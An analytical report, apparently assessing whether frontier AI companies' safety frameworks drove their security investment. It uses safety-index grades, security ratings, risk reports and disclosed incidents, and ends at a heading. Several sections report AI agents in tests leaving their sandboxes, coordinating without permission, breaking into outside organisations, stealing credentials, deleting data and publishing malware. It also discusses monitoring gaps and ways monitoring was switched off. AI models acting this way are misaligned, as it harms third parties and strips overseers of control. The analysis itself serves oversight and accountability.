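The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies in a series of reports. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The table shows the results for five American and British developers, all of which have published safety frameworks.

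| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | F | D | D- | No |

Anthropic's first place does not show that its security is the best. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about preventing the theft of model weights, so a company could greatly improve its weight security with little change in its grade. The nearest indicators cover bug bounties for system vulnerabilities, the monitoring and control of models used inside the company, and "risk treatment", which is part of the grade for safety frameworks. Another indicator covers the protection of safeguards against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's refusals.

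The overall grades also depend partly on how the frameworks are written, because safety frameworks are one of the six areas graded. If an assessor used the overall grades to show that companies with better frameworks are safer, some of the result would appear only because the grades already include the frameworks. The risk assessment grades are a little better for this purpose, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that area.

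Readers can only partly tell how much the index relies on the companies' own answers. The Institute drew on public documents, research papers and benchmark results, and used a survey to fill gaps. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 were about whistleblowing policies, 9 about safety practices, frameworks and teams, 6 about outside testing before release, and 3 about the use of models inside the company. The survey had no separate section on security, so it probably influenced the grades for governance and testing more than anything related to the security of model weights.

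Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company gains credit just for taking part. xAI did not answer, which may explain some of its poor result. Nobody outside the panel can work out how much, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The written findings on xAI are more useful than its grade. In its recommendations, the panel writes that there is no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and that no procedure connects a breach of one of its thresholds to a decision about release. If that is right, xAI has published a framework without the mechanism meant to turn a framework into investment. This finding counts against any general claim that publishing a framework makes a company invest, though not against Anthropic's claim about its own policy, which had a mechanism.

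Comparing grades between editions requires similar care. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. Between those editions, the Institute added indicators on major safety incidents and on military use of AI, so a company's grade could have risen or fallen even if its defences stayed the same. The panel also marked down Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, which is a change in policy rather than security.

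### The December 2026 reports on RAND levels

Few outside judgements deal directly with the security of model weights. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and industrial spies but not well-resourced states. Reuters relayed the report in an article that The Jerusalem Post published as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, noting that the *Financial Times* had cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the account.

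Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks stronger protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models.

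A company has a commercial reason to protect its weights, but also one to put off any protection that slows its researchers. If safety policies act as a forcing function that overcomes this reluctance, the effect should be easiest to see in tighter staff access and isolation. Rosen's criticism suggests that both companies still have a good deal of this work to do.

Anthropic objected to how the assessments had been described and replied that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a serious limitation, because an outside reviewer could easily miss a control that Anthropic keeps secret and would then rate the company too low.

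But a reviewer without access would also miss weaknesses that Anthropic keeps secret, such as an employee account with more privileges than anyone intended. The objection therefore makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by giving a reviewer access and publishing the resulting level, since the level would reveal very little to an attacker.

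The rating is also imprecise. A company could fall short of SL3 because it lacks one control or twenty. The published accounts do not list the missing measures, so readers cannot tell whether the gap is as small as "at or just below" suggests.

An assessor should count all the coverage as one piece of evidence, because the articles repeat one newspaper's reporting. Details also change as the story is repeated. The summary of Mehta's article puts both companies below level 3, but the body puts them at or below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai's commentary on the security of companies' internal models, likewise puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It would be additional evidence only if it drew on separate information.

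The rating is hard to use as evidence of what caused the investment, mainly because there is no earlier rating to compare it with. The nearest thing to a baseline is a report in The Washington Times (2024) on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. Gladstone's researchers had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, and the newspaper described the security at some leading laboratories as "pitiful". Gladstone refused to say which companies had which problems, to protect its sources.

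If some laboratories had pitiful security in 2024 and two of the leaders were close to SL3 in 2026, then security at the frontier has probably improved. But the investigators used different methods and may have been describing different companies. Developers across the industry also had reason to improve security regardless of their safety policies, since the threat of theft grew as models became far more valuable over those two years.

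Comparing the two companies is a little more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI were rated at about the same level, although Anthropic makes the stronger claim about its policy. Suppose the chance of such a tie is 0.6 if Anthropic's policy drove its security investment and 0.7 if it did not. A 50% starting belief that the policy drove the investment would then fall to 46%. The effect is small because OpenAI also has a framework, and because a five-step scale can give quite different companies the same rating. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear in the published accounts of these assessments.

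### What Anthropic concedes about its own defences

Anthropic makes some of the same admissions in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, summarises the appendix on weight security. The protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets that higher standard.

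Anthropic's admission about its own defences is credible, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Its remark about every other developer deserves less weight, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and benefits if readers think nobody is doing better.

The appendix names ten controls, including the limits on outgoing data, two-person approvals and approved-software lists that Anthropic described in 2025. It also lists hardware security keys and hourly re-login for staff with privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six they concern.

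Those redactions matter to anyone who relies on a particular control as evidence. Suppose an assessor has given Anthropic credit for the data limits, the approvals and the approved-software lists. If the six caveats were spread at random over the ten controls, the chance that none of them applied to those three would be only 1 in 30. Some caveats may be trivial, such as a short delay in covering a new office, but others could mean that a control does not yet apply to an important cluster.

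Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. New computing sites come online with security of varying quality, and attackers' abilities may improve faster than the company's defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy a model by training another one on its answers. This last reason complicates separating the effect of policy from the effect of fear of theft.

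If the RSP led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, it may therefore have increased the threat of theft, and so the company's spending on security. An assessor who attributed all such spending to fear of theft would miss this indirect effect of the policy. Nobody has measured the effect, and it is probably small compared with the effect of the models' rising value.

With these exclusions, Anthropic falls short of what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, version 3.4 of the RSP recommends that the theft of weights not significantly increase catastrophic risk, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Zvi was unimpressed that Anthropic still had only ASL-3 protections while it held an unreleased model more capable than any it sold.

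This suggests a limit to how far Anthropic's policy forced security investment. The policy set a target for ASL-3, and the company worked towards it. By August 2026 its models were far more capable than Claude Opus 4, but the range of attackers it aimed to stop had not widened to match. If the rising threat of theft alone had driven investment, the company should have moved towards defending against states as its models became more valuable to them. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach that level of defence, but the public evidence does not show how much.

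### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Some critics argue that Anthropic has not met even the ASL-3 standard. If they are right, the policy may have driven less investment than it called for. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made a version of this argument in November 2025, focusing on the cloud companies whose machines hold Anthropic's weights.

Anthropic's weights can be no safer than the data centres that store them. Amazon and Google, which develop competing AI models, run some of those data centres. The ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and a team inside either company that tried to steal the weights would already have physical control of the machines and detailed knowledge of the defences. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand such an attack and concluded that it was probably breaking its commitment.

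The answer to this argument depends on which attackers are in scope. Since May 2025 the policy has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must stop. A defender of Anthropic can argue that a cloud provider's employee with privileged access to the machines is such an insider, so the standard never required protection against the attack Habryka describes. A critic can reply that a rival company's espionage team counts as a corporate espionage team, and so is in scope, wherever its members work.

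The wording of ASL-3 alone does not settle whether it covers sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky recalls that even Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, though he thinks the company probably meets the version that excludes such insiders.

The reports about RAND levels do not settle it either, because SL3 and ASL-3 cover different attackers despite their similar names.

| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
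|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Covered | Covered |
| Corporate spies | Covered | Covered, with a dispute about those inside cloud providers |
| Disgruntled employees | Covered | Covered, unless they count as sophisticated insiders |
| States using previously unknown flaws | Not covered | Not covered |

A company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall just below SL3 because of the risk from insiders. Rosen's criticism and Anthropic's claim to meet its own standard can therefore both be true.

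The dispute suggests a way to test whether the policy drove the investment. If it did, protections against attackers on the policy's list should be more advanced than protections against attackers it leaves out. Anthropic's own account fits this prediction, since the company claims to defend against criminals and corporate spies but not against states or sophisticated insiders.

The excluded attackers are also the hardest to stop. Even a company with no policy would probably deal with criminals before foreign intelligence agencies, because criminals cost less to stop. Insiders are a better test than states because any company with valuable secrets has reason to worry about its own staff. If Anthropic were better than OpenAI at stopping outsiders but worse at stopping insiders, the policy's scope would be a good explanation. The published ratings are too coarse to show whether this is the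 case.

### What reviewers with inside access found

Anthropic's complaint about the RAND assessments implies that a reviewer with access to non-public material would view the company more favorably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed such material from Anthropic, and its record gives little support to that idea.

METR's reviews deal mostly with the risk that the models themselves behave dangerously, so they are more relevant to safeguards and monitoring than to the theft of weights. Anthropic shared additional non-public documents for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 edition. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

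In February and March, a METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. A certificate or disclosure score would almost never reveal this kind of result.

The August report shows how uneven the monitoring was. Anthropic checked every response in one category of agent traffic, but only 0.2% of a broad category of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If each record in the second category had an independent 0.2% chance of selection, a model that misbehaved in 100 records would have about an 18% chance of having at least one of them checked, rising to about 86% for 1,000 records. The chance of catching it would be lower, because a check could miss the misbehaviour.

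The public version acknowledges that there are simple ways to switch off the monitoring, but Anthropic removed the details to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. That reason is sensible, but without the details outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

METR saw more of the missing material when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. In its October 2026 review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or how Anthropic had trained them. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

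Anthropic has also had to correct its own earlier assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it revised a more favourable assessment from February after discovering a gap in its safeguards. Anyone relying on the February assessment would have thought the safeguards more complete than they were.

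METR's October finding should reduce the weight an assessor gives to a company's published descriptions. Suppose a reassuring public account of monitoring has a 0.9 chance of appearing if a company has invested heavily, and a 0.3 chance if it has not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the account raises a starting belief of 50% in heavy investment to 75%. If the company can leave out its worst examples, it can more easily write a reassuring account without the investment. If this raises the second chance to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the same account raises the belief only to 60%.

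## Disclosed breaches and incidents

A breach shows how a company's defences performed against one attacker on one occasion, while certificates and ratings are opinions about how well those defences should work. But breaches are hard to interpret as evidence about safety policies. A developer can invest heavily and still be breached, and the breach then gives it a reason to invest more, whatever its policy requires.

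### What each kind of incident tests

"Security incident" can mean at least five different failures, and companies' safety frameworks address only some of them.

| Kind of incident | What it tests | Did a framework promise to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders break into the developer | Network defences | Yes for model weights, up to a stated level of attacker; mostly no for messages and research notes |
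| An insider steals secrets | Limits on staff access, and monitoring of staff | In part; ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders |
| A supplier lets someone in | Control over contractors and partners | In part; Anthropic requires security controls of companies that host its models |
| Accidental exposure | Routine care with data | No, if the data is customers' conversations |
| A developer's own model enters other organisations' systems | Containment and monitoring of models | Not under ASL-3, which deals with stolen weights and weapons misuse |

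OpenAI comes closest to covering the last kind, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among its risks. The ChatGPT app for Mac is an example of accidental exposure. It stored conversations unencrypted until OpenAI patched it in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). That was careless, but it is hardly evidence about a policy on catastrophic risk.

As far as the public accounts show, nobody took model weights in any of the cases below, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the frameworks' main security promise has held. The 2023 Meta leak that RAND cited involved weights, but Meta had no framework at the time.

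### An intrusion, an insider and a supplier

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement agencies. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

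A *New York Times* report based on two anonymous sources made the OpenAI breach public in July 2024. The Star republished it as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI had already set up a Safety and Security Committee that included a former head of the National Security Agency, but the report did not link the committee to the breach. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. If so, some of that investment came before its safety framework.

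OpenAI opened its software bug bounty in April 2023, the same month it told staff about the breach. The timing may be a coincidence, since a bounty takes time to prepare. But outsiders could not have considered the breach as a cause of the bounty until July 2024, when the breach became public.

The best-documented insider case is at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. During that time, he was negotiating to join one Chinese technology company and founding another. The case became public when prosecutors indicted him in March 2024.

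A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. That August the judge overturned part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage but upholding the theft counts, and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The sentence was 11 months and 29 days in prison (Rosen, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, Infobae, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

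Ding, a disorganised thief, was therefore able to copy secrets for about eleven months. Egress limits would have done little to stop him, since he was taking documents. Google does not appear to have published what it changed afterwards. The copying ended before any frontier developer had published a safety framework, and three months before Google promised the White House a programme to detect insider threats. Neither Ding's theft nor the OpenAI intrusion is evidence that a framework failed, but both gave companies a reason to improve security even without a framework.

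In April 2026 outsiders appear to have used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to a small group of companies because of its hacking abilities. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes reports that a handful of people got in through a system linked to a contractor and had been using the model since its launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, because the developer can cut off the user. But restricted access was the model's main safeguard, and it apparently failed within days.

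### Models that entered other organisations' systems

The incident at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, began inside OpenAI's research systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first sign to 12 May 2026, when an AI agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not allowed the agents to communicate. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission.

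An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand its significance. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed testing the models' hacking abilities. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board they were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

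Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July, 56 days after the first unauthorised internet access but only two days after the alert. On 20 July it had also described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

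OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A count of the safeguards OpenAI had built would have included this system even though it was not used on these tests.

In response, OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, isolated its test environments more strictly and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

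OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed.

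All three happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open.

In the incident with the most serious effects, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

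Anthropic's search missed a fourth case. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found more tests with open internet access, including one from January 2026 that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that the model repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test prevented it from doing so. It then gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

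Anthropic disclosed the fourth case on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. By then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no other case as severe. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but it now concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An assessor should therefore treat the cause given in an early disclosure as provisional.

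| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | July 2024 | A newspaper |
| Google's chip and data-centre secrets | May 2022 to April 2023 | March 2024 | Prosecutors |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | Press reports |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
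| Anthropic's first three cases | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |

Someone other than the developer first disclosed four of these six incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. No search on the scale of Anthropic's appears to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

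### What the "tens of thousands" of incidents were

Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The figure came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow.

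This count covered model behaviour in internal tests as well as the real world, and included failed attempts to get around restrictions as well as successful ones. In some tests, staff were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most cases were nothing like the Hugging Face breach, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies.

Heavy testing can easily produce such a total. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempted escapes. Mills's sources said companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, though most tests are less provocative than that one.

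The total number of incidents also depends on what is counted. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack on its systems. In September, outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. These are two incidents if each event counts once, or about 35,000 if each action and post counts separately. Axios did not say what its sources had counted.

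A broad definition of an incident can still be useful, because a company can learn a lot from near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that did or could have caused harm, so a failed escape may qualify. But Axios's figure and Anthropic's four cases cover different things, so an assessor can't compare them directly.

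### Why known incidents can rise as security improves

Outsiders can count only the incidents that somebody detects and discloses. A company that improves both its defences and its monitoring, and discloses everything it detects, could therefore report more incidents even if it suffers fewer.

| | Incidents | Chance of detecting each | Known incidents | Undetected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
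| Before | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| After | 6 | 70% | About 4 | About 2 |

The company has 40% fewer incidents, but its public record shows twice as many. Undetected incidents, which outsiders cannot see, have fallen by more than three quarters.

Similarly, Anthropic's publicly known cases of this kind rose from zero to four in about six weeks in the summer of 2026, although all four had happened before the search began. An assessor should date incidents by when they occurred and record how thoroughly the company searched for them. Anthropic found no further severe cases in 481 million transcripts, which is reassuring mainly because the search was so large, but it relied on automated screening that could have missed some.

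Companies sometimes disclose failed attacks, which also add to the count of disclosed incidents. In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had emailed malware to its staff, and that its existing controls had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes (Fortune (2024)). This is modest evidence that its defences worked, although companies choose which successes to announce.

A lack of disclosed incidents is even harder to interpret. It may mean that a company is safe, that it failed to notice its incidents, or that it noticed them and told nobody. In the next example, the figures are invented and each incident has an independent chance of becoming public.

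| Company | Incidents in a year | Chance of detecting each | Chance of disclosing a detected incident | Chance of public silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and open | 1 | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Poor at detection | 5 | 20% | 100% | 33% |
| Secretive | 3 | 90% | 30% | 39% |

A year with no disclosed incidents is almost equally likely at all three, so it barely helps an outsider tell them apart. Real companies fit more than one row. OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion but did not disclose it, while Anthropic did not know about the January 2026 case until August.

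The details of a disclosed incident are better evidence than the fact that it happened. Useful details include whether the developer or the victim noticed first, how long detection took, and whether an existing control limited the damage. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, Hugging Face's announcement came three days before OpenAI's own alert, which counts against OpenAI's monitoring more than the incident alone does.

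### Who must disclose, to whom and how fast

No general rule requires developers to tell the public about incidents like these. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe the threat of death or injury is imminent. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their published frameworks, according to CalMatters (2025).

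The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it includes unauthorised access to model weights, theft of weights and loss of control of a model, but only if these result in death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under those terms, a developer could leave the theft of a frontier model's weights unreported if nobody was hurt.

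The Hugging Face incident was the law's first prominent test. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, citing its own incident.

It also matters when the 15 days begin. The Assembly's analysis counts them from the incident, while Davis Wright Tremaine, writing after the governor signed the law, counts them from discovery. If they run from discovery, the deadline never starts for an incident the company doesn't notice.

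| Source of the duty | What developers should report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (large developers only) | The same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
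| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breaches and serious harm | The EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious security breach |
| OpenAI's promised standard | Misbehaviour by its models | The public | OpenAI had not said in September 2026 |

Outsiders may learn little even when a developer reports an incident to California. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that Cal OES will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The regular summaries described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also go to the office, and outsiders cannot use them to judge a particular company unless somebody publishes them.

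The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an agent-filled wiki is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define when companies should share such incidents (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). Anthropic has promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

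Voluntary disclosure standards will affect this evidence, because a company's count of disclosed incidents will jump when it starts publishing every incident above a certain severity.

### When a breach explains the investment

A breach can prompt the same hiring and spending that a company later credits to its policy. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated test environments and restricted internet access, which matches the route the agents took. It also tightened control over model weights, but the agents are not known to have stolen any, so that measure fits the Astra finding better than the incident.

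A breach at one developer can also cause spending at its rivals. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and began its review because of the breach at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, and asked outside testers to check before every test that their environments are sealed. Using Anthropic as an unaffected comparison for OpenAI that summer would underestimate the breach's effect, because both companies were responding to it.

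Anthropic's largest known shift of staff towards security came before these disclosures. In early April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

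The 150 engineers were twice the maximum number of people Anthropic could have had working in security in May 2024, judging by the 8% figure and the company's size. But data on job advertisements would not have included them, because Anthropic already employed them.

The July incidents cannot have caused a project that started in April. Anthropic said it started the project because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was using many more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. It did not mention the RSP in its explanation. These reasons fit the rising threat of theft and the company's growth much better than they fit the policy.

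The policy may still have influenced the decision without Anthropic mentioning it. An assessor might estimate a 40% chance that Anthropic would explain such a project without mentioning the RSP if the policy had been an important cause, and a 70% chance if it had not. If the assessor initially put the probability that the policy was important to the April effort at 50%, it would then fall to 36%. This is only weak evidence about the preparations for ASL-3 in 2024 and 2025, which Anthropic does credit to the policy.

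Breaches that companies keep secret are the hardest to allow for. Suppose someone in early 2024 had found that OpenAI's security hiring rose during 2023 and levelled off after the company published its Preparedness Framework that December. They might have concluded that OpenAI was preparing for the framework. Once the intrusion became public in July 2024, they would have had to consider it as another possible cause, especially since Bana and colleagues found that breaches increase security hiring. Any conclusion that a policy caused a rise in security investment should therefore leave some probability for an undisclosed breach.

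## Policy revisions, deadlines and release dates

Companies choose when to revise a safety framework and when to release a model, but not when a breach happens. If a model is due for release before its protections are ready, the company has to delay the release, release the model with incomplete protections or change the wording of the requirement. The order of events can show which it did.

### Building the timeline

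A timeline for this purpose needs four rows: the versions of the policy, the protections each required, the protections the company reported ready, and the models it released. Anthropic keeps every version since 2023 on its website with notes on what changed, so an outsider can fill in the first two rows quite precisely but must rely on the company's word for the third.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February and March 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 24 February 2026 |
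|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Required protections | ASL-3 past a threshold, as a list of measures | ASL-3 past a threshold, as results to achieve | ASL-3 as before; promise to define ASL-4 tests early dropped | ASL-3 without sophisticated insiders | As on 14 May | ASL-3 maintained or improved; anything stronger partly a recommendation to the industry |
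| Protections reported ready | ASL-2 | Many ASL-3 security measures; safeguards in development | Classifiers on public trial | No announcement | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Model releases | ASL-2 models | ASL-2 models | Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2 | None | Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 | None |

Release dates are a better guide to when safeguards were needed than to when security was needed. Customers can misuse a model only once they have it, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) accordingly sets conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it. Developers may also use a model long before they release it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic staff were already using heavily in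 August 2026. An assessor who dated the need for security from that model's release would be months late.

### What the order of events can show

If a policy drives investment, work on a protection should begin well before a model needs it. Anthropic's record fits this prediction. In October 2024 the company published non-binding plans for four layers of ASL-3 safeguards: access controls, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks. It launched a system along these lines seven months later. *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company had thought it might need ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, before concluding that it did not.

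This early start is better evidence about safeguards than about security. It overlaps with the evidence from the classifiers, so it does not count as separate evidence.

A release delayed until protections were ready would be stronger evidence, because delay costs money. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 protections that did not yet exist. The company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, so the absence of a visible delay does not show that it ignored the policy.

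There is no public sign that Anthropic held back Opus 4. Anthropic released the model and its protections on the same day, as the policy required, but this would also have happened if managers had fixed a launch date and told the safeguards team to meet it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim against release dates, because they can see a delay only if the company had announced the original date.

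Loosening a requirement shortly before a release counts most against the claim, because it suggests that the release schedule determined the policy.

### Version 2.2 and the eight days before Opus 4

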